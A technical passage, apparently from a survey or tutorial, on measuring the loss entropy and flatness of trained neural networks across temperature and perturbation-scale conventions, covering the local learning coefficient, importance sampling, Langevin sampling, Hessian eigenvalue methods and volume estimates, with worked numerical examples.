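*Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (Zhang, Saxe and colleagues, 2018) used the log-determinant alone, defining the entropy of a minimum as −(1/2N) Σ log λᵢ, where N is the number of weights. A single zero eigenvalue makes this infinite, so when the Hessian had zero or negative eigenvalues, the paper kept only the large positive ones. The resulting formula has no (r/2) log(σ²/T) term, and omitting that term can reverse a ranking. The sum of log λ is 0 for network A and 1.099 for network B's one curved direction, so A is flatter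 by this measure, although B is flatter by log Z at every low temperature.

### The effective number of directions

Differentiating log Z with respect to 1/T gives −⟨ΔL⟩, the average loss increase under the Gibbs distribution with its sign reversed. Applying this to the quadratic formula gives

⟨ΔL⟩/T = ½ Σ σ²λᵢ/(σ²λᵢ + T)

Each term of the sum is between 0 and 1 when no eigenvalue is negative. It is close to 1 if the curvature λᵢ is far above T/σ², close to 0 if λᵢ is far below it, and ½ if the two are equal. The sum is therefore a soft count of the directions that the data constrain, with T/σ² as the cut-off curvature. Ji and colleagues point out that this sum equals the number of well-determined parameters, which David MacKay introduced in Bayesian statistics in 1992.

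At T = 0.01 the count is 1.98 for network A, matching its two curved directions, and 0.997 for network B, matching its one. At T = 10 the counts are 0.18 and 0.23, so by this measure neither network has even one constrained direction. The counts are equal at T = 3, where log Z still favours A.

The relation also works in reverse, and the loss doesn't have to be quadratic. If we plot ⟨ΔL⟩/T against log T, the area under the curve from infinite temperature down to a given temperature is −log Z at that temperature. At T = 1 this area is 0.693 for both A and B, but as the temperature falls, B's curve rises earlier and levels off near ½, while A's starts more slowly and keeps rising towards 1.

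In a real model, the two ends of this curve can carry different information. Ji and colleagues computed the eigenvalues for all 144 components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) of the language model Pythia-1B at 154 points in its training. They used the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the model's predictions change with its weights, instead of the Hessian of the loss. They then removed each component and measured how much the predictions on a bracket-matching task changed. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in the trace, which is the high-temperature end, had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removal. Much of this correlation came from a trend common to the whole model. The low-temperature count was more specific to individual components, but it did not follow the growth of a component that was already part of the bracket-matching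 circuit.

### The local learning coefficient

As T approaches zero, ⟨ΔL⟩/T for a quadratic loss approaches half the number of curved directions. For other losses it approaches a different number, the local learning coefficient, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced as a measure of a trained network's complexity. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different weights give the same function.

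The local learning coefficient is defined by the volume of the weights near a minimum whose loss is within a tolerance τ of the minimum's. As τ shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as a power of τ, and the coefficient is the exponent. For the bowl w₁² + w₂², the area is proportional to τ, so the coefficient is 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero along both axes, the area shrinks only as τ^¼, so the coefficient is ¼. A lower coefficient means that more of the nearby weights are almost as good as the minimum. The coefficient is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance halves, so the bowl and the valley that illustrated the work of Urdshals and colleagues have coefficients of 1 and ½.

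The coefficient describes a limit, so a smooth change of variables leaves it unchanged. Lau and colleagues note that such a change can alter the volume at a fixed tolerance. It can also alter log Z at a fixed temperature.

Their estimator is ⟨ΔL⟩/T, with T = log n/n for n training examples. They write the inverse temperature as nβ and set β = 1/log n. With 50,000 examples, T is about 0.0002. If ⟨ΔL⟩/T has already settled at a value c at this temperature, then n⟨ΔL⟩ equals c log n, which is also the leading term of −log Z at the much lower temperature 1/n. One measurement at T = log n/n therefore replaces an integral over all temperatures above 1/n.

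Lau and colleagues first tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units and whose exact coefficients are known from theory. They generated several hundred random networks with between about a thousand and 100 million weights, and the estimates followed the theoretical values over the whole range. They then trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Larger step sizes, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated coefficient and raised test accuracy, even among networks whose training loss had reached zero. The true coefficient of a ResNet is unknown, so these estimates are useful only for comparing networks. The experiment also doesn't show that a lower coefficient causes better accuracy, since the training settings changed both.

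*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests the estimator on other small models with known answers. For linear networks with a bottleneck of width r, theory gives 100r − 0.5r², and the fitted curve was about 87r − 0.43r². For polynomials with up to about a thousand coefficients, theory gives half the number of coefficients, and the estimates were lower. The finite temperature probably explains this better than Lakkapragada's suggestion that the limited range of the inputs lets different coefficients produce the same function, since two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval. With 500 data points, the temperature log n/n is 0.012. If the inputs are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 and the loss is the squared error, the curvature along the coefficient of x¹⁰ is about 0.0000001. At σ = 1 that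 direction counts as flat, even though its curvature isn't zero.

Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023), in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, use the local learning coefficient to argue against Hessian-based flatness in general. They call the flatness of a minimum "a terrible proxy for basin volume". Many eigenvalues of a network's Hessian are zero, so the paraboloid it defines has infinite volume. The usual correction adds a small constant to the zero eigenvalues, which makes the volume finite but ignores the higher-order terms that determine the basin's true volume.

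This objection applies to the quadratic formula for loss entropy. The Gaussian p acts as the small constant, adding 1/σ² to each λᵢ/T, but the formula leaves out the higher-order terms. The objection doesn't apply to the definition of loss entropy, which uses the actual loss. For a single weight with ΔL = a⁴ and σ = 1, the Hessian is zero, so the formula gives log Z = 0 at every temperature. The true value is −0.478 at T = 1 and about −1.49 at T = 0.01. To match these values, a quadratic loss would need a curvature of about 1.6 at T = 1 but only 0.19 at T = 0.01, so the effective curvature depends on the temperature.

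The estimator can give meaningless values when the trained weights are not at a minimum. On a constant slope of 1 with σ = T = 1, the Gibbs distribution is centred one unit downhill and ⟨ΔL⟩/T is −1, but a number of directions cannot be negative. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) recommends treating any such value as a response at one finite scale and reserving the name "learning coefficient" for the low-temperature limit at a minimum. Large language models are unlikely to be at a minimum of their loss when training stops. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, suggest that the estimates look sensible anyway because they describe a simplified loss that includes only the patterns in the data that the model has learned, and the trained weights may well be at a minimum of that loss.

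### Conventions for T and σ

Published work chooses the two settings in several ways, and the choices are very far apart.

Entropy-SGD varies only the scope γ and keeps the temperature T at 1, which is high for a classifier. A network that guesses uniformly among ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of log 10, or about 2.3. If the trained loss is close to zero, a perturbation that reduces the network to guessing still gets about a tenth of the weight of one that leaves the loss unchanged.

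Bayesian statistics leads to T = 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. When the loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct answers, exp(−nL) is the probability that the network assigns to the whole training set. The Gibbs distribution is then the Bayesian posterior over the weights, with the Gaussian p as the prior. Zhang and colleagues rewrite this posterior in terms of averages per example and per weight, and find that the ratio of weights to examples acts as a temperature. The more weights there are per example, the more probability the posterior gives to a wide, shallow minimum relative to a deep, narrow one.

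Lau and colleagues raise the Bayesian temperature by a factor of log n and set γ = 1 in most of their experiments, so σ = 1. Later users of the estimator often drop the dependence on n. Urdshals and colleagues treat n, β and γ as hyperparameters. Chen and Murfet report nβ = 10 and γ = 300 for the language model Pythia-6.9B, so T = 0.1 and σ ≈ 0.058. They say temperatures other than log n/n are convenient because the sampler behaves better.

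Bruno, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, tie the two settings together. Their training method, fSGLD, adds noise to every gradient step, with a size that depends on T, and computes each gradient at weights that it has randomly perturbed with scale σ. Under their assumptions the weights end up close to a Gibbs distribution in which L + ½σ² tr(H) replaces the loss. Dividing the extra term by T gives σ² tr(H)/(2T), the high-temperature form of −log Z. The rule for σ is

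σ = T^((1+η)/4), with η between 0 and 1

With this scaling, σ²/T grows as T falls, so the curvature penalty remains, while σ⁴/T shrinks, so the quartic terms eventually become negligible. The paper uses η = 0.1, which makes σ⁴/T shrink slowly. At T = 0.0001, σ is about 0.08, σ²/T is 63 and σ⁴/T is still 0.4.

The table compares the conventions, using n = 50,000 for those that depend on the number of examples. The last column gives the curvature at which a direction counts as half constrained.

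| Convention | T | σ | Cut-off curvature T/σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-SGD | 1 | 1/√γ | γ |
| Bayesian posterior, prior with σ = 1 | 0.00002 | 1 | 0.00002 |
| Lau and colleagues, γ = 1 | 0.0002 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Chen and Murfet, Pythia-6.9B | 0.1 | 0.058 | 30 |
| Bruno and colleagues, η = 0.1 | Free | T^0.275 | T^0.45 |

The cut-offs in the second and fourth rows differ by a factor of more than a million. An estimate made with the Pythia settings can hardly be a count of constrained directions. Chen and Murfet's main theorem about these estimates requires every curvature to be below the cut-off. Under the quadratic formula, each direction then contributes less than ¼, and the estimate behaves more like a total curvature. Chen and Murfet could not find measurements of the largest curvature in a big language model, but they cite a value of about 150 for a small ResNet, well above 30. Ji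 and colleagues write that, with these settings, a weak pull towards the trained weights lets the samples move to places where the model's predictions have changed, while a pull strong enough to prevent this outweighs the loss, so that q is almost the same as p. They avoided this problem by explicitly restricting the samples to a region where the predictions stay nearly the same.

Bruno and colleagues tested their coupling between σ and T by varying each while holding the other fixed. Performance was best when the implied η was between 0 and 1, and it changed little within that range. This is decent evidence that training with perturbed gradients works best when σ and T change together, but weaker evidence for the exact exponent. The bounds behind the rule also contain constants that grow exponentially with the number of weights. Finally, the rule comes from a method for training networks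 and may not suit measurements on a trained network.

Chen and Murfet treat the inverse temperature as a control on resolution in a language model. For example, at high temperature only common bigrams (pairs of consecutive words) affect the estimate, since losing a rare one barely changes the average loss. As the temperature falls, rarer bigrams begin to count towards the model's complexity. Chen and Murfet also remark that researchers had hardly studied the effect of changing the temperature, beyond tuning it to make the sampler work.

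### What happens when the temperature changes

The quadratic formula assumes that the landscape has the same curvatures at every temperature. The clearest evidence against this is an experiment by Jules, Brener and colleagues (2023) in *Charting the Topography of the Neural Network Landscape with Thermal-Like Noise*. They trained a network with 883 weights to fit 300 random points with random labels. They then kept taking gradient steps with added Gaussian noise, so that the weights followed a Gibbs distribution around the minimum at a chosen temperature.

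At any one temperature, the loss fluctuated as if the landscape were quadratic. Its average was proportional to T, and the size of the fluctuations implied between 20 and 60 constrained directions. But the eigenvalues of the Hessian at the points the network visited also rose in proportion to T, whereas in a quadratic landscape they would have stayed the same. The autocorrelation time of the loss changed by four orders of magnitude, in inverse proportion to T, which is also inconsistent with fixed curvature.

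Jules and colleagues trace this to the cross-entropy loss. A confidently classified example adds almost nothing to the loss, which therefore depends mainly on the few examples near the boundary between classes. If θ measures how far the weights have moved towards misclassifying one of these examples, that example's loss is roughly B·exp(aθ), where a and B are constants. The second derivative of this function is a² times the function, so the curvature is proportional to the loss, and the average loss is proportional to T.

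If the relevant curvatures are λ = kT for some constant k, then σ²λ/T equals kσ², which does not depend on T. Changing T would then make little difference to the measure, and σ would determine almost all of it. Another of their experiments also suggests that σ matters more than T. When they let the weights drift at random, without gradients, the loss hardly changed up to a certain distance from the minimum and then rose by orders of magnitude. That distance was the same at every temperature. The network was tiny and its labels were random, so it is unclear how much of this carries over to large networks and real data.

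Temperature can also affect performance on unseen data. In *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches*, Zambon, Caruso and colleagues (2026) sampled networks with up to about a million weights from a Gibbs distribution, using a method that corrects for minibatch noise. The networks sorted noisy vectors into ten classes. About a tenth of the vectors were closer to a wrong class than to their own, so the lowest achievable test error was about 0.1.

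For the largest network, the average loss jumped at T ≈ 2×10⁻⁷. The test error was lowest just above the jump, at about 0.113, and stayed near that level up to about T = 10⁻⁶. Below the jump, at T = 10⁻⁷, the networks overfitted, with a training error of 0.014 and a test error of 0.17. At much higher temperatures they failed to learn the training data. Ordinary training with the Adam optimiser did about as well, reaching 0.112, but it needed early stopping (halting training when the error on held-out data starts to rise). The sampled networks stayed at their best level without early stopping.

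The training set had five examples per weight, or about five million, so 1/n is also about 2×10⁻⁷. The jump therefore occurred almost exactly at the temperature of the Bayesian posterior. This may be a coincidence, and a second experiment does not support a general rule. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of clothing, 1/n is about 1.7×10⁻⁵. Zambon and colleagues used temperatures about 30 to 330 times lower, and the test error stayed at about 0.2, with no overfitting. The penalty on large weights was about 100 times stronger in that experiment, which may have prevented overfitting.

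The best temperature in this experiment may not be the best one for loss entropy. Zambon and colleagues looked for good networks anywhere in weight space, with only a penalty on the size of the weights, whereas loss entropy describes the surroundings of one trained network.

### Reporting a curve

Since the ranking of two networks can depend on T, it makes sense to report loss entropy over a range of temperatures, alongside ⟨ΔL⟩/T. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) similarly estimates the local learning coefficient at several temperatures, fits a line against 1/log(nβ) and takes the intercept as the low-temperature value. It also warns that at too high a temperature the samples may cross into another basin, in which case the result no longer describes the original network.

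It is best to choose σ first, based on something outside the measurement. If the concern is rounding error or noisy hardware, σ should match the size of that disturbance. Otherwise, a fixed fraction of the typical weight in each layer, as Ji and colleagues use, is at least easy to interpret. T should then start high enough that T·log Z is constant, which is the regime of total curvature, and decrease as far as the sampling remains reliable. Repeating the sweep at two or three values of σ shows whether only the ratio σ²/T matters. If it does, the curves coincide when plotted against that ratio, and any separation between them comes from terms beyond the quadratic. Readers also need to know whether the loss is averaged or summed over the n examples, because that changes T by a factor of n.

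Networks with the same −log Z at one temperature can rank in opposite orders at higher and lower temperatures. Suppose a third network, C, has a million weights and a curvature of 0.0000014 in every direction, with σ = 1 as before. At T = 1 its −log Z is 0.693, the same as for A and B. At T = 10 the values are 0.069 for C, 0.095 for A and 0.131 for B, so C is the flattest of the three. At T = 0.01 they are 69.3 for C, 4.6 for A and 2.9 for B, so the order is reversed.

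## Estimating loss entropy on a trained network

The quickest way to estimate loss entropy is to follow the definition by perturbing the network many times and giving more weight to copies whose loss rises less. Once σ and T are chosen, the procedure has six steps.

1. Fix a set of training examples and use it for every copy. Switch off data augmentation, dropout and anything else random.
2. Compute the loss L(w) of the unperturbed network on those examples.
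3. Draw K perturbations ε₁, …, ε_K from the Gaussian p = N(0, σ²I). (Scaling the noise to the size of each weight changes p but none of the steps.)
4. Record the loss increase ΔLᵢ = L(w+εᵢ) − L(w) for each copy.
5. Give each copy a share qᵢ proportional to exp(−ΔLᵢ/T), with the shares adding up to one.
6. Compute −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ and subtract log K.

The procedure requires K + 1 evaluations of the loss, and the recorded increases can be reused at every temperature. In step 5, first subtracting the smallest ΔLᵢ from every ΔLᵢ helps because exp(−500) is zero in single precision.

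Step 1 matters because sampling noise in the measured loss can greatly change each copy's share. If two equally good copies are evaluated on different random samples of the data, their measured losses might differ by 0.05. At T = 0.01, one copy would then get about 148 times the share of the other. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, always measured sharpness on the same training points without augmentation, even for networks trained with it.

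### Equal damage gives a high score

The score in step 6 has a serious fault, which we can see with just four copies. Both sets of loss increases in the table have a mean of 0.1.

| Loss increases | T | Entropy of the shares | Mean increase | log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.386 | 0.1 | −1.000 |
| 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.058 | 0.1 | −0.566 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 1.386 | 0.1 | −0.100 |
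| 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 | 1.381 | 0.1 | −0.095 |

Four equal increases give the maximum loss entropy, log 4 = 1.386, at any temperature, as with the four equally damaged copies in the earlier example. Local entropy, log Z, ranks the two sets in the opposite order. Among all sets of increases with the same mean, equal increases always give the highest loss entropy and the lowest log Z.

The fault gets worse as networks grow, because randomly perturbing many weights raises the loss by nearly the same amount every time. In a bowl with a million weights, the same curvature in every direction, and σ²λ/T = 0.001, the loss of each perturbed copy rises by about 500 ± 0.7 times the temperature. Despite this large increase, the score is only 0.25 below its maximum, which wrongly indicates a nearly flat bowl, whereas log Z is −499.75.

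Statisticians know this problem from importance sampling, which draws samples from one distribution and reweights them to represent another. They call the effective number of copies, the exponential of the entropy of the weights, the perplexity. Martino and Elvira (2026), in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, warn that equal weights, which give the best possible perplexity, can also arise in "catastrophic scenarios", such as when every sample lies in a flat tail of the target distribution. The perplexity depends only on the weights, not on where the samples lie.

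Reporting two more numbers from the same loss increases, their plain mean and log Z, fixes this problem. In the million-weight bowl, both immediately show that the perturbations raise the loss enormously.

Loss entropy proper, S(q) − S(p), also avoids the fault, since it equals log Z for this bowl. Estimating it from the shares requires the earlier correction for the squared length of the perturbations, which is very noisy because that length varies from copy to copy. With 1,000 copies of the million-weight bowl, the standard error is about 35 nats. The earlier identity gives loss entropy as log Z + (⟨ΔL⟩ − ½⟨ε·∇L(w+ε)⟩)/T. Using it requires one backward pass per copy to compute the gradient, but reduces the standard error to about 0.03 nats in the same example.

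### Why random copies run out

The second difficulty, which is harder to fix, is that the copies come from p but the averages in these formulas are over q, and in many dimensions the two distributions may barely overlap. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that somewhat more than exp(KL(q‖p)) samples are enough for a good estimate, provided that log(q/p) does not vary too much under q. Under the same condition, an estimate from far fewer samples is almost certainly wrong. They also worked out the case of a Gibbs distribution, where the aim is to estimate Z.

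Suppose a quadratic loss has 100 curved directions with σ²λ/T = 3 in each, and is flat in the others. Each curved direction contributes ½(log 4 − ¾) = 0.318 to the relative entropy, so KL(q‖p) is 31.8 nats, and the required number of copies is about 7 × 10¹³. The theorem gives only a rough estimate, because the logarithm of the density ratio has a standard deviation of 5.3 here, so the true requirement could easily be 200 times larger or smaller. Even the low end of that range is too many copies to evaluate in practice.

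A sample that is too small still produces estimates, but they are too low. The estimate of KL(q‖p) cannot exceed log K, because the entropy of K shares can't be negative. The estimate of log Z is too low because it depends almost entirely on the copy with the smallest loss increase. The table shows typical results for the 100-direction example, calculated from the distribution of the smallest of K loss increases.

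| Copies K | Largest possible estimate of KL(q‖p) | Typical estimate of log Z |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | −107 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | −91 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | −82 |
| Exact value | 31.8 | −69.3 |

The more familiar way to choose a sample size is to require a small variance, but this takes far more copies than necessary, about 10¹⁸ in the example. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that the variance can even be infinite while the relative entropy is finite and the theorem still applies. The paper also derives that the guaranteed error falls as K to the power −¼ once the sample is past the threshold. Guaranteeing a tenfold smaller error therefore requires 10,000 times as many copies, although this is a worst-case bound and typical errors should shrink faster.

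Whether random copies will be enough can be checked in advance with little computation. If no eigenvalue is negative, KL(q‖p) is at most σ⁴ tr(H²)/(4T²), its high-temperature form. The trace of H² is the average of ‖Hv‖² over random vectors v with independent standard Gaussian entries, and *Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima* uses that fact to compute the norm of the Hessian without forming the matrix. A handful of products Hv is enough for a rough estimate. A thousand copies are plenty if the bound is 3 nats. At 300 nats, the bound may be too pessimistic, but it's wiser to use another method.

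Random copies therefore work at high temperatures and fail at low ones.

### Langevin sampling

Langevin dynamics avoids the problem by moving a single copy of the network around until its positions follow q. Each step goes downhill, pulls the copy back towards the trained weights, and adds noise:

ε ← ε − η(∇L(w+ε) + (T/σ²)ε) + √(2ηT) ξ

Here η is the step size and ξ is a vector of standard Gaussian noise, drawn anew at each step. The strength of the pull, T/σ², equals the cut-off curvature at which a direction counts as half constrained.

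Chaudhari and colleagues use this method in the inner loop of Entropy-SGD, with a step size between 0.1 and 1. At each step, they give the newest position a weight of 0.75 in the running average, so the average depends mostly on the last few positions.

These settings suit training but not measurement. Chaudhari and colleagues multiply the noise by a factor between 0.0001 and 0.001, whereas their definition of local entropy, with T = 1, would need a factor of √2. Ignoring minibatch noise, the loop therefore samples at a temperature of at most 5 × 10⁻⁷. The ratio σ²/T is unaffected, so the quadratic formula would give the same value, but the loop covers a neighbourhood at least 1,400 times narrower than the definition implies. The loop is also too short at 20 steps. On CIFAR-10, with a step size of 0.1 and an initial scope of 0.03, the influence of a copy's starting point takes over 300 steps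 to fade along a flat direction.

An accurate measurement needs a step size η that is small compared with the inverse of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. If η times that eigenvalue is 0.1, the variance along that direction is 5% too large; at 1 it is double the correct value, and above 2 the copy diverges. The largest eigenvalue was 40 in the earlier digit classifier, so keeping the error to about 5% requires a step size of at most about 0.0025. At that step size, the copy takes about 400 steps to largely lose its dependence on the starting point along a flat direction if the cut-off curvature is 1, and 400,000 steps if it is 0.001. Each step needs a gradient, and a minibatch gradient adds noise that raises the temperature above the intended value.

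A Langevin run gives ⟨ΔL⟩ but not log Z. To find log Z, one runs Langevin dynamics at several temperatures and plots ⟨ΔL⟩ against 1/T. The area under the curve from 0 to the final 1/T equals −log Z. Physicists call this method thermodynamic integration. In the 100-direction example, five evenly spaced values of 1/T and Simpson's rule give −log Z = 69.6, against an exact 69.3. The value at 1/T = 0 needs only ordinary random copies, so four Langevin runs replace 7 × 10¹³ independent samples. With log Z known, the gradients from the run at the final temperature give loss entropy through the identity above.

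*Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima* uses the norm of the gradient of local entropy as a shortcut and estimates it with the Entropy-SGD loop. It runs the loop from the finished weights without updating them and reports γ‖w − μ‖, where μ is the running average of the loop's positions. This takes only a few gradient evaluations. The exact norm is zero at the minimum of any quadratic loss, so any nonzero value the loop returns there comes from its noise. A well-mixed loop would wander further in a flatter basin and so give a larger norm, whereas a measure of sharpness should be smaller there. The paper reports that the norm responded to the average curvature in tests on 100-dimensional quadratic losses with a known minimum. That response must come from the noise and the finite number of steps, so the result is hard to carry over to a network with other settings.

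Li and Zhang (2023), in *Entropy-MCMC*, removed the nested loop altogether. Their sampler moves two sets of weights together, the network θ and a guide θₐ, with joint probability proportional to

exp(−f(θ) − ‖θ − θₐ‖²/(2η))

where f is the loss summed over the whole dataset and η, here a variance and not a step size, sets how tightly the two are tied. Averaging over θ leaves a distribution for the guide that is proportional to the exponential of its local entropy (in the unnormalised form that includes the depth of the basin). The guide's gradient is just (θₐ − θ)/η, so it needs no backward pass, and a step costs about the same as ordinary Langevin sampling apart from the memory for a second set of weights. For strongly convex losses, Li and Zhang proved that the sampler converges almost as fast as the ordinary kind and faster than Entropy-SGD.

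One demonstration of Entropy-MCMC uses a landscape with two basins, a sharp one with variance 0.5 and a flat one with variance 1, each holding half the probability. Starting near the ridge between them, 1,000 steps of ordinary training or Langevin sampling ended in the sharp basin, and Entropy-MCMC ended in the flat one. This is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because the guide's distribution is the original one blurred by a Gaussian, and blurring moves hardly any probability between separate basins. Over a long run the guide would spend about half its time in each, so the experiment shows only which basin the sampler tends to enter first.

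The gains on real networks are modest too. On CIFAR-100, averaging the predictions of 16 sampled ResNet18 networks gave 79.16% accuracy with Entropy-MCMC and 78.79% with Langevin sampling, compared with 76.49% for ordinary training. Langevin sampling, which doesn't use the guide, thus produced most of the improvement over ordinary training.

Entropy-MCMC can compare the local entropies of regions by how often the guide visits them, but only if those entropies differ by no more than a few nats. The guide would essentially never visit a region that is 100 nats worse. Measuring one trained network requires fixing the guide at its weights, which reduces the method to ordinary Langevin sampling from q.

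### Using the Hessian's eigenvalues

If the loss is close enough to quadratic, we can estimate its entropy without sampling perturbations. The closed form, −½ Σ log(1 + σ²λᵢ/T) = −½ tr log(I + σ²H/T), needs only the eigenvalues λᵢ of the Hessian H. The Hessian of a large network is too big to store, but multiplying it by a vector v takes about as much compute as a few gradients. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) approximates this product with ordinary gradients, subtracting the gradient at w − hv from the gradient at w + hv, for a small h, and dividing by 2h.

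Stochastic Lanczos quadrature turns such products into the sum. It starts from a random vector v whose entries are +1 or −1. For any matrix A, the average of vᵀAv over such vectors is the trace of A, so the problem reduces to finding vᵀ log(I + σ²H/T) v. The Lanczos algorithm scales v to length one, multiplies it by H, subtracts the part that lies along the previous vectors, scales the remainder to length one, and repeats. After m rounds the overlaps form a small m × m matrix with non-zero entries only on and beside the diagonal. If its eigenvalues are θⱼ and the squared first entries of its eigenvectors are ωⱼ, then

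vᵀ log(I + σ²H/T) v ≈ N Σ ωⱼ log(1 + σ²θⱼ/T)

For the two-weight bowl with curvatures 3 and 1 and σ = T = 1, starting from the vector (1, −1) picks up only the curvature of 1 and gives 2 log 2. Starting from (1, 1) picks up only the curvature of 3 and gives 2 log 4. The average is log 8, and multiplying it by −½ gives the exact value, −1.040.

*An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) explains the method for a machine-learning audience and argues that a small number of random vectors is enough to estimate the density of eigenvalues. Estimating the total accurately can take more vectors. In the 100-direction example, where the total is −69.3, the standard error can be as high as 9.8 with one vector, 3.1 with ten and 1 with a hundred. At 50 rounds per vector, a hundred vectors take 5,000 products.

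The θⱼ and ωⱼ don't depend on T or σ, so one computation gives the whole curve of loss entropy against temperature. Existing software includes *PyHessian* (2019), which Zhang, Sun and Liu used to study the spectrum of each layer. *WinQ* (2026) estimated the Hessian spectrum of language models from 200,000 training tokens.

Memory is often the limiting factor. Rounding errors make the Lanczos vectors lose orthogonality, which produces spurious duplicates known as ghost eigenvalues. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) gives pseudo-code for the remedy, which is to subtract the components along all earlier vectors at every round. This requires storing all the vectors. According to *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020), m rounds require m passes over the data and storage for m vectors, each as long as the weight vector. For ten million weights and a hundred rounds, the vectors take up about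 4 gigabytes in single precision.

At larger scales it becomes impractical. *HessFormer* (2025) estimated the spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but could run only ten rounds before ghost eigenvalues appeared. According to the paper, this should have little effect on its own results, because random vectors of that size average out well. Loss entropy is harder to estimate, because it sums a tiny contribution from each weight. With 70 billion weights and σ²/T = 1, an average error of 10⁻⁹ per eigenvalue changes the total by 35 nats.

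It is better to leave negative eigenvalues unchanged as long as 1 + σ²λ/T stays positive, and to report the closed form as undefined at temperatures where it does not. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) adds the size of the most negative eigenvalue to every eigenvalue, which is harmless for the upper bound it needs. For the digit classifier at σ²/T = 1, however, this would raise about 44,800 near-zero eigenvalues to 0.46 and lower the result by roughly 8,500 nats. Zhang, Sun and Liu take absolute values instead. For an eigenvalue of −0.46, this changes the contribution from +0.31 to −0.19, which is a small error but gives the contribution the wrong sign.

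The closed form also assumes fixed curvature, and the experiment by Jules and colleagues showed how badly that assumption can fail.

### Measuring volume from radii

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume of the region around a trained network in which its behaviour barely changes. This volume is closely related to loss entropy, but it uses a sharp boundary instead of weighting perturbations gradually by exp(−ΔL/T). Scherlis and Belrose mostly define the boundary by the network's outputs rather than its loss. A perturbed network is inside if the average relative entropy between its predictions and the original's is below a cut-off, usually 0.01 nats. Relative entropy has the advantage of being exactly zero at the trained weights, even if training stopped short of a minimum.

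The method picks a random direction, uses binary search to find the distance r at which the network crosses the boundary, and repeats this for 100 to 3,000 directions. The volume is proportional to the average of r^N, where N is the number of weights. This estimate is correct on average, but with any practical number of directions it is, in their words, "millions of orders of magnitude too small".

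An ellipsoid with half its axes of radius 1 and half of radius 10 shows why. Its volume depends on the geometric mean of the radii, 3.16. But a random direction mixes all the axes, and the short ones limit its radius, so in many dimensions nearly every measured radius is about 1.41. This underestimates the volume by a factor of 2.2 per dimension, or about 350,000 orders of magnitude for a million weights. The directions that determine the correct average are so rare that no sample will contain them. Random copies fail in the same way, because the one copy with the largest contribution determines the estimate of log Z.

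Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by stretching the random directions towards the flatter axes and then correcting for the stretching. They take the stretching factors from an estimate of the Hessian's diagonal, or from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already keeps. Since the probability of overestimating by m orders of magnitude is at most 10⁻ᵐ, the larger of two estimates is almost always the more accurate, which makes it easy to compare different stretchings. To their surprise, the full Hessian hardly helped on a network with 4,810 weights, while its diagonal helped a great deal. They suspect that the flattest directions at the centre do not quite line up with the longest directions of the region.

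Scherlis and Belrose also replace plain volume with probability under the Gaussian from which training started, because weights with no effect, such as those attached to pixels that are never used, would make the volume infinite. For the language model Pythia 31M, they estimate the chance of drawing an equivalent network at random from this Gaussian as one in 10 to the power 3.6 × 10⁸. That is nearly 12 decimal digits per weight, while single-precision numbers carry only about seven. Either many weights ended up far outside the range of the starting distribution, or the estimate is still much too small. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how far the estimate is from the true value, and suggest checking it with thermodynamic integration, a slower method.

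Comparisons between networks may be sounder than the absolute figures. The estimated volume fell steadily as Pythia trained. Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, and a "poisoned" version whose training rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. The poisoned network ended with a smaller volume and generalised worse. But it had the larger volume for much of training, until its loss on unseen data began to diverge at around 30,000 steps. This fits the idea that volume shrinks as a network learns more, whether or not what it learns is useful. Comparing volumes therefore means little when the networks are at different stages of training.

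### Checking an estimate

Agreement between estimates from several random seeds is not enough to show that they are accurate. In the 100-direction example with 10,000 copies, the estimates of log Z vary by around 4 nats from seed to seed, but all of them are about 20 nats too low, so an error bar computed from the seeds would exclude the true value.

It is more informative to estimate KL(q‖p) at several values of K, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 copies. If the estimate rises by nearly 2.3 (log 10) each time, it is tracking log K and reflects the sample size rather than the network. It can be trusted only after it has levelled off well below log K. For Langevin sampling, the equivalent check is to double the number of steps, halve the step size, and see whether ⟨ΔL⟩ changes.

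Chatterjee and Diaconis looked for a formal test of this kind and found that the usual one, the estimated variance, is nearly useless because it tends to pass at a sample size that does not depend on the problem. They also doubt that an estimate of the relative entropy would do better, since it depends on the sampling being tested. The same objection applies to the effective sample size in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016), which equals the exponential of the entropy in step 6 of the simple procedure. A high value can mean either that the network is flat or that the sample missed everything important.

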